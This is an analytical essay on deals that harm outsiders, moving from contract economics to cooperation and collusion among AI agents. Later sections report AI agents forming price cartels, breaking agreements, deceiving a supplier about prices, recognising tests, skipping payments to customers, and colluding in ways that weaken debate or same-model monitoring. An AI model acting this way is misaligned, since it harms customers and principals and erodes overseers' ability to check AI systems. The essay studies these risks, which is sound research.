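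No other level of damages would serve the pair better. Write Δ for the contract price minus the damages, which is the most that the entrant can charge. The entrant sells with probability Δ and leaves the pair with 1 − Δ. Otherwise the incumbent makes the good and the pair has 1/2. The pair's expected gain is

Δ · (1 − Δ) + (1 − Δ) · ½

which is highest at Δ = 1/4, whereas the total for all three is highest at Δ = 1/2. Georgiadis, in *Module 8*, another set of lecture notes, compares the pair to a monopsonist, meaning a sole buyer who holds the price down and accepts that some sellers will walk away.

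How the buyer and the incumbent share their gain makes no difference to the entrant. At a price of 3/4, the incumbent keeps the whole gain. If they lowered both the price and the damages by 1/32, each would expect 9/32, but the entrant could still charge no more than 1/4.

The entrant would be worse off if the pair knew c when they set the damages. They could then leave any entrant with lower costs than the incumbent just enough to cover those costs. Every such entrant would enter, the total would return to 5/8, and the pair would take all of it.

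### Objections to the example

Economists of the Chicago school had argued since the 1950s that no rational firm would use an exclusive contract to keep a rival out. Suppose monopoly pricing brings the incumbent 9 from each buyer and costs that buyer 12. The buyer loses more than the incumbent gains because the buyer purchases less at the higher price. A buyer would want at least 12 to give up the chance of a cheaper seller, but the incumbent would pay at most 9.

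In Aghion and Bolton's contract the entrant bears the cost, so the incumbent doesn't have to compensate the buyer with its own money. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley showed in *Naked Exclusion* (1991) that other buyers can bear it too. Georgiadis gives an example with three buyers and an entrant that needs at least two of them to cover its fixed costs. The incumbent pays two buyers slightly more than 12 each to sign exclusive contracts, and the entrant stays away. The incumbent then earns 9 from each of the three buyers and keeps almost 27 − 24 = 3. The third buyer loses 12 and receives no compensation.

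If the incumbent can approach the buyers one at a time, it doesn't have to pay any of them. The first buyer knows that if it refuses, the incumbent will still find it worthwhile to sign the other two. It gains nothing by refusing, so it signs for free. The second buyer then does the same, because the incumbent could pay the third instead.

Renegotiation is a more serious problem for Aghion and Bolton's result. Suppose an entrant with a cost of 0.4 offers the good at just under 1/2. The damages would normally stop the sale, but the buyer and the incumbent would do better to waive them and share the small saving. An entrant who expects this will offer 1/2 whatever the contract says, and will keep its whole profit. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that renegotiation alone destroys the result, but that the result returns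 if there is scope for investment. The entrant's protection therefore depends partly on the buyer and the incumbent being unable to commit not to renegotiate.

### Segal's general condition

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, brings many such cases into one model. One party, here called the proposer, offers contracts to a number of others, and each one's payoff depends on what the rest sign. Each accepts if that is at least as good as refusing while everyone else accepts. A proposer who makes public, binding offers will give each of them exactly that much and no more, so the proposer's profit is

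(total gain of all the parties) − (sum of what each would get by refusing)

If nobody's payoff from refusing depends on what the others sign, the second term is fixed, so the proposer does best by making the total as large as possible. This holds even if the contracts affect those who do sign, because the proposer has to compensate them.

If the second term is not fixed, the proposer can also profit by making refusal less attractive. When each signature hurts those who refuse, the proposer collects too many signatures. The three buyers are an example, since each exclusive contract makes the entrant less likely to come. When each signature helps those who refuse, the proposer collects too few. One of Segal's examples is a corporate raider who would run a company better. A shareholder who declines to sell still benefits from the improvement, so the raider must pay for it in the share price,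 and some worthwhile takeovers don't happen.

The rule about direction also requires that the total gain depend only on the total amount traded and that everyone trade in units of the same size. Segal constructs a case without these assumptions in which there is too much trade even though trade helps those who refuse. The rule also doesn't determine the size of the distortion, which may be zero.

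More sophisticated contracts can remove the inefficiency while still pressuring people to accept. If each person's terms can depend on everyone else's answers, the proposer can offer the arrangement with the largest total payoff and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest outcome available. The proposer never has to carry out the threat. Segal doubts that this would work with very large numbers of people. If a few replies are lost at random, one person's answer hardly affects the outcome, and the inefficiency returns.

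Efficiency in the model covers only the proposer and the people who receive offers. Segal points out in a footnote that it has no moral appeal when the contracts also affect others, such as consumers. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer with no costs supplies two shops, which can sell at a price of 1 minus the total quantity. The three firms together do best if each shop takes 1/4 and the price is 1/2. But if the manufacturer deals with each shop in private, then once the first shop has bought 1/4, the manufacturer and the second shop gain by raising the second order to 3/8. When both shops foresee this, each ends up taking 1/3, and the price falls to 1/3. This is inefficient for the firms, whose joint profit drops from 1/4 to 2/9, but their customers pay a third less per unit. If the manufacturer could make a promise that both shops could check, the price would go back to 1/2.

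### Why outsiders rarely buy their way in

In principle, the entrant could pay the buyer and the incumbent not to sign. The contract is worth 2/32 to them and costs the entrant 3/32, so any payment between those amounts would leave all three better off. In Aghion and Bolton's model, the entrant is not there to make the offer. But even outsiders who exist and know about a deal often fail to stop it.

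One reason is that organising can cost each person more than they stand to lose. Suppose a project does $8 million of harm, spread evenly over a million people, and its backers would drop it for $2 million. Each person loses $8. If it takes each of them $10 worth of time and effort to find the others, agree on an offer and collect the money, nobody will bother. AI agents could help a great deal if, for a few cents, they could read about a planned project, find others who stand to lose and join a common fund.

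Even when organising is easy, people can still leave the payment to others. Suppose H in the earlier example is eight neighbours, each of whom loses 1 from the dirty project, and A and B will build the clean one for slightly more than 2. If all eight contribute, each pays about 0.25 to avoid a loss of 1. But any one of them could drop out, knowing that the other seven would still pay. The payment is worthwhile for any group of three or more, so the neighbours could end up with exactly three contributors, each paying about 0.67, while the other five pay nothing. They could also end up with none, because a single volunteer achieves nothing. If each joins independently with the same probability, joining and staying away are equally attractive when that probability is about 24%. Three or more then join only 29% of the time, and the rest of the time A and B build the dirty project.

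In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (working paper 1997, journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson centre their criticism of Coase on voluntary participation. They argue that if agreements are truly voluntary, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In their model of a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient result. They also outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency.

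People may be somewhat more cooperative than this theory predicts. When subjects played Dixit and Olson's game in the experiment in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, the outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory implies, particularly in larger groups. The experiment doesn't show whether AI agents would cooperate as much. An agent that closely follows its principal's interest has every reason to let the neighbours pay.

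Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give an example in which bargaining fails even though those who do not pay can be excluded. It answers defenders of Coase who treat clean air as a special case because such exclusion is impossible there. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good one costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But if one family refuses to take part, the other will buy the poor cable alone and sell access for 10, ending up with 20 − 25 + 10 = 5. The family that refused gets 20 − 10 = 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating. The result depends on a family being able to ignore all offers until the cable is in place, which Ellingsen and Paltseva consider a natural part of what "voluntary" means. They are less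 sure of another assumption, that a family which holds out in this way cannot make an early offer of its own.

Lack of money is a simpler obstacle. A person who would suffer badly from a project but owns almost nothing cannot pay its backers enough to stop, so the bargain reflects the small payment they could make rather than the harm. Borrowing helps only if avoiding the harm brings in cash to repay the loan, as it might for a promising new company but would not for a family that wants to keep its river clean for swimming.

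### When three parties cannot settle

Even outsiders who join the bargain may not stay in it. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen made this point in 1981 with an example of two polluting factories, A and B, and a laundry, C. The factories are not liable for the damage. The figures below are profits in thousands of dollars.

| Who cooperates | Joint profit |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | A 3, B 8, C 24 |
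| A and B | 15 |
| A and C | 31 |
| B and C | 36 |
| All three (both factories close) | 40 |

The best result is for C to pay both factories to close. That deal is stable only if every pair gets at least what it could earn by breaking away. A and B need 15 between them, A and C need 31, and B and C need 36. Adding these up counts each firm twice, so the three need at least (15 + 31 + 36) / 2 = 41, but they have only 40. Whatever the split, some pair would do better by leaving. Economists say such a game has an empty core. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would keep making and breaking deals forever.

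Coase disagreed in a reply also called *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*. He worked out what would happen if the firms kept switching partners and split each gain evenly. Their average profits would settle at about 4.3, 9.3 and 25.3, for a total of 39, so all three would prefer a lasting agreement that gave them 4.75, 9.75 and 25.5. He suggested that they could enforce it with penalties. A factory that reopened would pay 10 per period to C, and C would pay 20 to any firm that it left out of a side deal. Ellingsen and Paltseva add that an empty core shows only that one method of analysis makes no prediction, which is different from predicting failure.

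This is a good answer if all three firms sign at the same time. But Coase's penalties are the same device as Aghion and Bolton's damages. If B and C sign first and promise each other heavy penalties for leaving, A cannot get in without the consent of both. The ability to make binding contracts protects whichever group forms first, and outsiders tend to organise late.

### When better bargaining helps outsiders

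All of these deals harm somebody outside them, but many other deals do not. Whether outsiders should want the parties to bargain well depends on whether the deal the parties prefer would leave outsiders better or worse off than if the talks failed.

| Deal | If the parties fail to agree | If they agree | Outsiders' interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartel | Sellers undercut each other | Prices rise | Failure |
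| Exclusive contract | Newcomers compete freely | Newcomers pay to get in or stay out | Failure |
| Peace that spares bystanders | The parties fight | They divide the prize | Success |
| Shared safety standard | Each cuts corners | Each takes precautions | Success |

In the earlier dispute over something worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting. If the fight would also cost bystanders 30, a settlement saves the two sides 20 together and the bystanders 30. For the safety standard, suppose that testing costs each of two AI companies 6, and that each company's tests save each company 4 and the public 20. Neither company will test alone, since it would spend 6 to save itself 4. If both agree to test, each gains 8 − 6 = 2 and the public gains 40. In both cases, outsiders gain more from the agreement than the parties do.

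The type of deal is only a rough guide to whether it helps or harms outsiders. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria reduced the risk of war among themselves by each taking a piece of Poland. Two large companies could agree on a safety standard too expensive for any small rival to meet. An exclusive contract can also give a supplier the confidence to make an investment that later benefits everyone. A cartel can help people who live next to a factory if it cuts the factory's output. One deal can help some outsiders and harm others, so its effect has to be worked out for each group.

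A game that *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses to argue for cooperation illustrates the point. Two AI agents each provide one half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, so its quality, q, is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent receives q, and the one that chose the lower number gets a bonus of 4. If they tie, each gets a bonus of 2. Humanity wants q to be high but is not a player.

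If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. But if one drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and each keeps gaining by undercutting the other until both choose 0. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives each agent 2 and humanity nothing, even though both agents care almost entirely about q. An enforceable agreement to choose 7 would raise the agents' joint payoff from 4 to 18 and humanity's from 0 to 7.

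If the agents' payoffs and their agreement stay the same but q is instead a price that outsiders have to pay, the effects on outsiders reverse. The undercutting that ruined the service now keeps the price at 0, and the agreement that helped humanity raises it to 7.

### Cooperation between AIs, wanted and unwanted

Cooperative AI is the field that studies how to make AI systems better at finding and keeping agreements with each other and with people. Its most serious argument concerns the third row of the table. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk argue that a world with several very powerful AI systems has a distinct danger, which is that the systems could fail to reach a bargain and the resulting conflict could be catastrophic for everyone.

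They think that making each system faithful to its developer would not be enough, because two faithful systems can still serve developers who want incompatible things. They also think that developers cannot safely leave the problem to the AIs, partly because a system may lock itself into a demand before anyone has worked out how to avoid a clash, as in the earlier example of AIs that bind their successors. They conclude that developers should coordinate in advance, either by building separate but compatible systems or by building one system together.

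Research into the remedies Clifton mentions, such as agents that let a counterpart inspect copies of them, could make such a conflict less likely. Outsiders would gain a great deal if the research succeeded, since a war between powerful AIs would probably harm others besides the AIs that started it.

The Center's researchers think one joint system is preferable from an altruistic point of view, though developers may have some reasons to prefer separate ones. That seems right for avoiding war, since a single system has no rival to fight. But a joint system, like the merged AI described earlier, may give no weight to the interests of anyone except its makers. The altruistic case therefore depends on whose interests count as well as on how many systems there are.

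Researchers in cooperative AI have recognised for some time that cooperation can do harm. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out much of the field's agenda, warns that agents that cooperate well can harm those they exclude and undermine competition that benefits society. It adds that work on cooperation may also improve the ability to coerce, since understanding what another agent wants is useful for threatening or deceiving it. Good and bad kinds of cooperation are also hard to separate, according to the paper, because successful cooperation often relies on punishment and rivalry.

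*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the problem more prominence. It sorts failures among AI agents into three types: agents with the same goals fail to coordinate, agents with different goals end up in conflict, or agents collude by cooperating when people do not want them to. Better cooperation helps with the first two types but contributes to collusion.

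Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that people do not always want AIs to cooperate. Besides price-setting, they mention safety methods that rely on competition between AI systems. In one method, called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. If the two cooperated instead, the judge would learn much less, so making AIs better at cooperating could weaken a method people use to keep AI safe.

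The disagreement is mostly about how much weight each danger deserves. If failed bargains could end in a war that kills most people, even a small reduction in that risk justifies accepting many overpriced goods. This is a strong argument for work on peace between AIs, and it would be decisive if higher prices were the worst result of collusion. It is much weaker if the same bargaining abilities would let a coalition of advanced AIs exclude humans altogether, because then successful bargains could also end in catastrophe.

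### Skills that help cooperation more than collusion

Researchers in the field have proposed reducing this conflict through "differential progress", which means favouring cooperative skills that do not help collusion, or harmful behaviour generally, to the same extent. The proposal is attractive, but the game about quality and price shows how demanding it is. An agent that looks only at the players' payoffs cannot tell the game's two versions apart, so any skill that helps it reach agreement in one will help it equally in the other.

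The same problem applies to specific skills. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss agents that can read each other's source code. The simplest version cooperates if the other agent's program is identical to its own. A more robust version cooperates 1% of the time without checking, and otherwise simulates the other agent and copies what it does. Two companies could use either program to keep a promise about safety testing, but two sellers could also use it to keep an agreement to fix prices. Sellers who rent the same AI model from the same supplier may already be running nearly identical agents.

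Making deals public would usefully let a regulator see what the parties have agreed, but it would not separate good deals from bad ones either. Aghion and Bolton's contract cannot be secret, because the entrant lowers its price only if it knows about the damages.

Methods for making conflict less destructive look more promising for third parties, but they can also harm them. If two AIs could settle a failed negotiation with a forfeit instead of an attack, bystanders would be much safer. But when the conflict is between two sellers and the attack is a price war, replacing it with a private forfeit would deprive their customers of lower prices.

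Renegotiation has the opposite pattern. If the buyer and the incumbent can easily reopen their contract, they will waive the damages, which protects the entrant. But easy renegotiation could also undo a useful promise. Suppose two AI companies agree that both will halt work if either skips a safety test. If one then skips a test, both may prefer to carry on, in which case they will rewrite the agreement if they can easily do so.

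The proposal has a better chance if it distinguishes between the settings in which people develop and use skills, since it probably cannot succeed by sorting the skills themselves into safe and dangerous ones. For instance, tools for verifying an arms agreement between two governments may need access to military sites and the consent of both states, and would be of little use to two online shops, whereas general training in bargaining is not tied to a particular setting.

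Developers could also train agents to take account of outsiders, which depends on the agents' values rather than their skill. To test for this, an experiment could have the same agents play both versions of the quality and price game and tell them each time how outsiders would fare. An agent that took account of outsiders would agree to 7 when q is quality and refuse when q is a price. A slight concern for outsiders might not be enough. In the example of the clean and dirty projects, A and B still chose the dirty one whenever H's weight was below a quarter of their own.

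Such an agent would also cost its principal money. In the price version, refusing the agreement leaves each seller with 2 instead of 9, so a seller choosing between two agents has a clear reason to pick the one that accepts.

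## Price agreements between AI sellers

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to keep their prices up. The bargain works for the sellers, who earn more by not undercutting each other. Their customers pay the higher prices, and the deal does not need their consent. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether AI agents make this kind of harmful bargain, partly because prices are easy to measure and can be compared with the competitive price predicted by economic theory.

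### What a cartel costs its customers

Suppose a good costs 10 per unit to make, and buyers want 100 − p units when the price is p. If competition drives the price down to 10, buyers take 90 units. The most they would have paid for a unit ranges from almost 100 down to just over 10, so their surplus, the total difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, is ½ × 90 × 90 = 4,050. The sellers make no profit.

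Sellers who act together choose p to maximise (p − 10) · (100 − p), which gives a price of 55. They sell 45 units and earn 45 on each.

| Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |

The buyers lose 3,037.5, of which 2,025 goes to the sellers. Nobody gets the other 1,012.5, which is the surplus lost when people who would pay more than the good costs to make, but less than 55, go without it.

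If the sellers can make side payments to each other, 55 is the only single price that is Pareto efficient for them, because any other price leaves them less profit to share. Once the buyers are counted too, 55 is inefficient. In principle the buyers could pay the sellers to go back to 10, but the sellers would want at least 2,025, which would leave the buyers with at most half the surplus they had under competition. Thousands of shoppers would also have the same trouble organising as the neighbours of the dirty project.

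If the sellers could instead charge each buyer exactly what that buyer was willing to pay, all 90 units would sell and the total would return to 4,050. This would be efficient for buyers and sellers taken together, but the sellers would get all of it. AI agents that can estimate what each customer would pay could bring a cartel closer to this result, which wastes less than a single price of 55 but is worse for the buyers.

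### How sellers keep to a price without a contract

A cartel usually cannot ask a court to enforce its agreement. Two sellers who split the market at a price of 55 earn 1,012.5 each per period. Each is tempted to charge 54.99 and take the whole market, which would earn it almost 2,025 in that period. But if the other responds by charging 10 from then on, the undercutter earns nothing afterwards.

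Let δ be the value to a seller today of one unit of profit next period. Keeping to the agreement is worth

1,012.5 · (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1,012.5 / (1 − δ)

which is more than 2,025 whenever δ is above ½. With n sellers, each has a smaller share to protect, and δ has to be above 1 − 1/n. For eight sellers that is 0.875.

The price war is a credible threat because once one seller charges 10, the others can do no better than charge 10 themselves. Fast software makes the condition on δ easy to meet. If sellers check each other's prices every hour, undercutting brings only an hour of extra sales, and profit an hour from now is worth almost as much as profit today. But the argument fails if everyone knows which period will be the last. Nothing deters undercutting in that period, so the sellers have no future cooperation to protect in the period before it, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation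 in every earlier period.

The same threat can support any price between 10 and 55, so the sellers still have to settle on one. The collusion is explicit if they communicate to do this, and tacit if they only watch each other's prices. For example, a petrol station might raise its price, wait to see whether the station across the road follows, and lower it again if not. Buyers lose the same amount either way, but competition law generally requires an agreement, so tacit collusion is much harder to challenge in court.

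### Experiments with and without a private channel

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found tacit collusion between simple learning programs. The simulated sellers learned by trial and error which prices earned the most profit. They ended up above the competitive price without communicating, and punished a price cut before returning to the higher price. Other economists have argued that such results can arise merely because the programs tried too few alternatives. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish and colleagues, 2024) tested agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same simulated market. Those agents also kept prices up, and their notes included the aim of avoiding price wars.

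*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which three to eight agents played a pricing game. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

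The first result is clear evidence of explicit collusion. The second is harder to interpret, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition. The interpretation depends on how far the matched price was above 10, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

Anthropic attributes the collusion to the agents' similarity. Copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they can stop competing with each other. But similarity can also lead agents to make the same mistake. In another Anthropic experiment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate, they all betrayed each other at the same moment and did badly.

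### Markets that mix different models

If collusion depended on similarity, buyers would be safer when competing shops used models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers, each running on the cheapest model from one of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, and a DeepSeek model. Every seller had a unit cost of 1. In each of 200 rounds, the agents saw the prices from the last 20 rounds and their own sales and profits, and set their next price. They could not communicate. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination or undercutting.

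The competitive price in this market is 1.33, which is above cost because each seller's product is slightly different. Joint profit is highest at a price of 2.05, where each seller earns 0.20 per round, compared with 0.08 under competition. A seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so each seller has a strong incentive to undercut.

Lee ran each combination 20 times and measured the last 50 rounds. In the table, the sellers' gain is 0% if they earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the full cartel profit. The buyers' score is 1 under competition and 0 under a perfect cartel.

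| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' gain | Buyers' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.94 |

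Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers came closest to a perfect cartel. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average. After about 30 rounds, both they and the Claude sellers mostly stopped changing their prices, so prices stayed near the level they had reached. Buyers did best with one seller of each model. Across all the combinations, including three more that paired GPT with another model, Lee found no significant difference between mixed and uniform markets. The effects of particular pairings are also uncertain, since none remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

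The GPT sellers' profits were low because their prices drifted so far above 2.05 that customers left, not because the sellers competed. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, while describing the arrangement in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. These outcomes were bad for both buyers and sellers, which shows that agents that bargain poorly do not necessarily charge low prices.

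One of Lee's results does not fit the theory of repeated play, in which the threat of a price war deters sellers from undercutting each other. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18%. Two DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this by pricing about six cents below two Gemini sellers, and their profits were higher by roughly a quarter of the gain from collusion. High prices seem to have lasted in these markets mostly because the agents stopped reacting. A more capable agent might end the high prices by undercutting its rivals more effectively, or it might learn to punish undercutting and make the high prices more stable.

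### Cartels in a simulated vending business

The testing company Andon Labs has studied price agreements between much stronger models. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final account balance. In the competitive version, *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Claude Opus 4.6 had already formed a price cartel in Vending-Bench in February 2026, according to Futurism. In May, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models did. The next model, Claude Fable 5, was worse. It was the only model to propose price agreements in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never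 did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which explains part of the difference, but its messages were also more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

Andon Labs published the most recent Arena results in September 2026, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. The table lists them with the earlier counts, including some from other business simulations that the company runs internally.

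| Model | Setting | Price agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 internal simulations | In 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 internal simulations | In 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 Arena games | In all 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 Arena games against each other | None |

The samples are small, and the rivals differed between sets of games. A model that would accept a price agreement but never propose one will appear unwilling to collude if no rival proposes one. But that can't fully explain the result for Opus 5.5, which considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

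Agents did not always keep to the prices they agreed on. In a July game, all the models were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to sell for no less than $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and gave it a chance to take its rivals' customers. TechRepublic reported in *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* that Opus 5 also broke agreements with rival agents.

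Customers benefit when a seller breaks a price agreement by undercutting the others, even if the price falls by only a cent at first. If AI sellers could read each other's source code, such cheating would be harder, and buyers would lose one of their few protections.

### Objections to the experiments

All of these markets are simulations, and the agents sometimes know it. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered proposing a price agreement under the name "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. An agent might behave better if it thought its customers were real.

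A model might also behave better because it suspects a test. In November, Andon Labs said that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised the solo version of the game and remembered details from the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and it ordered so cautiously that it missed wholesale discounts. The cartel counts could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real shops. Fable 5 colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct rather than on how much harm it does. If so, tacit collusion would be among the last kinds of misconduct it gave up, because it is hard to detect.

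A second objection is that the agents maximised profit because the researchers told them to. The instruction does matter. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that agents told to value future profits kept prices above the competitive level, while agents told to care only about the present priced competitively, as the condition on δ predicts. But a shop owner who hands pricing to an agent will probably ask for long-term profit too, and none of the instructions in Lee's experiment suggested collusion as a way to get it. An owner could also tell the agent not to collude, but Lee cites work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it.

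The number of sellers is a better reason to doubt that collusion would be widespread. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient sellers and 36% above with three, but only 11% above with four and 3% with five. Giving two sellers different data cut the increase from 22% to 7%, and pairing a language model with a simple learning program prevented lasting coordination. These results suggest collusion would be a problem mainly in markets with a few similar, well-informed sellers.

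Other results are less reassuring. Four Claude sellers in Lee's market charged over 40% more than the competitive price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five agents running on GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The four largest, which together held 95% of the market, produced less than the competitive level in all three experiments. The smallest produced more than that level and benefited from the others' restraint. Every firm earned at least the competitive profit. Anthropic's games had up to eight sellers, and the private channel probably made agreement easier. There does not seem to be a number of sellers above which buyers are safe, but buyers have more reason to worry when the sellers can talk.

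Developers may also be able to train collusion out of their models. Opus 5 took part in cartels in every Arena game and its successor, Opus 5.5, in none, so more capable models do not inevitably collude. But progress has been uneven. Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models, Fable 5 then colluded more, and Opus 5.5 still deceives its suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

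Refusing a proposal by email is also easier than avoiding tacit collusion, which needs no proposal. A model could turn down every invitation to fix prices and still learn that its rivals raise their prices when it raises its own. Tests that look only for incriminating messages would miss this, so testers also need to compare prices with the competitive level, as Lee did.

### Evidence from real markets

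The evidence from real shops concerns older pricing software. Lee's review of this evidence includes a study by Assad and colleagues (2024) of German petrol stations in places where two stations compete. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Software that simply cut costs or predicted demand better should have raised a single adopter's margin too, so the increase seems to depend on how the two programs respond to each other.

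Musolff (2022) found patterns of price changes on Amazon that fit tacit collusion. But Brown and MacKay (2023) found that all sellers' prices can rise when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology. Software can therefore raise prices without two similar programs learning to cooperate, so a price rise after companies adopt AI agents would not by itself prove collusion.

Comparable evidence for language models in live markets does not seem to exist yet. It will be hard to collect, because researchers outside a company can rarely see which model sets its prices or what instructions the model has. A regulator could ask for both. The regulator could also re-run the agents in a copy of the market, tell one seller to undercut the others, and see whether they punish it.

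## Settlements that set aside what the agents' users asked for

When sellers' agents fix prices, the sellers profit at their customers' expense. Agents can also make deals that harm the people they work for, their principals. Principals are then outside the bargain, because the agents settle between themselves how to do the principals' tasks, or whether to do them at all, without the principals' consent. Economists worked out much of the theory decades ago for employees and contractors.

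### A worker, an inspector and an absent owner

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) considers an owner who cannot check a worker's output and hires someone else to do it. In the main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. An inspector counts the faulty pieces in a sample and reports to the owner, but can understate the count.

Suppose careful work costs the worker 3 in effort and makes a batch worth 20 to the owner, while a careless batch is worth 10. The sample always shows whether the work was careful. The owner pays the worker a bonus of 5 for a clean report and pays the inspector a flat 2.

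| | Worker | Inspector | Owner | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest inspector | 2 | 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Side deal | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 10 |
| No inspector, no bonus | 0 | – | 10 | 10 |

If the inspector is honest, careful work earns the worker 5 − 3 = 2 and careless work earns nothing, so the worker takes care. An inspector on a flat wage has no reason to lie unless the worker offers one. But the two can agree that the worker will be careless, the inspector will report a clean sample, and they will share the 3 that the worker saves in effort. The owner then loses 10 and would have done better without an inspector.

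A higher flat wage would not help, since the inspector gets it whatever the report says. A large reward for finding faults would not help either, because the worker could be careless on purpose and split the reward with the inspector. Tirole concludes that if the owner sees only the delivery of the goods, and the worker and inspector can secretly pay each other, the owner cannot get the inspector's information at any price.

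The hidden payments are rarely in cash, because cash is too easy to trace. Tirole mentions workers who refrain from striking or complaining, and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. People need time to return such favours, so collusion is easier in long relationships. Organisations can respond by rotating supervisors, using outside auditors, or imposing rigid rules. But outside auditors often know less than supervisors, and rigid rules keep organisations from using what supervisors know.

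An AI reviewer that checks one piece of work and then shuts down cannot collect favours later. But it may still be a poor check if it is a copy of the agent it reviews, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, recommends using different models to monitor agents, ideally from a different family.

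### Contracts that leave nothing to gain from a side deal

The owner can do better by sometimes learning the truth. Suppose customers return half of all careless batches and a tenth of careful ones, and the owner fines the inspector F whenever a batch that passed inspection comes back. Carelessness then raises the expected fine by 0.4 × F and saves the pair 3, so the pair loses from the side deal once F is above 7.5.

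An honest inspector still pays the fine on one batch in ten, so will want at least 0.75 more in wages. The owner gets that 0.75 back in fines, so preventing the deal costs the owner nothing if the inspector doesn't mind an uncertain income. If the inspector asks for 1.25 because of the uncertainty, the owner is 0.5 worse off than if side deals were impossible, even though nobody colludes.

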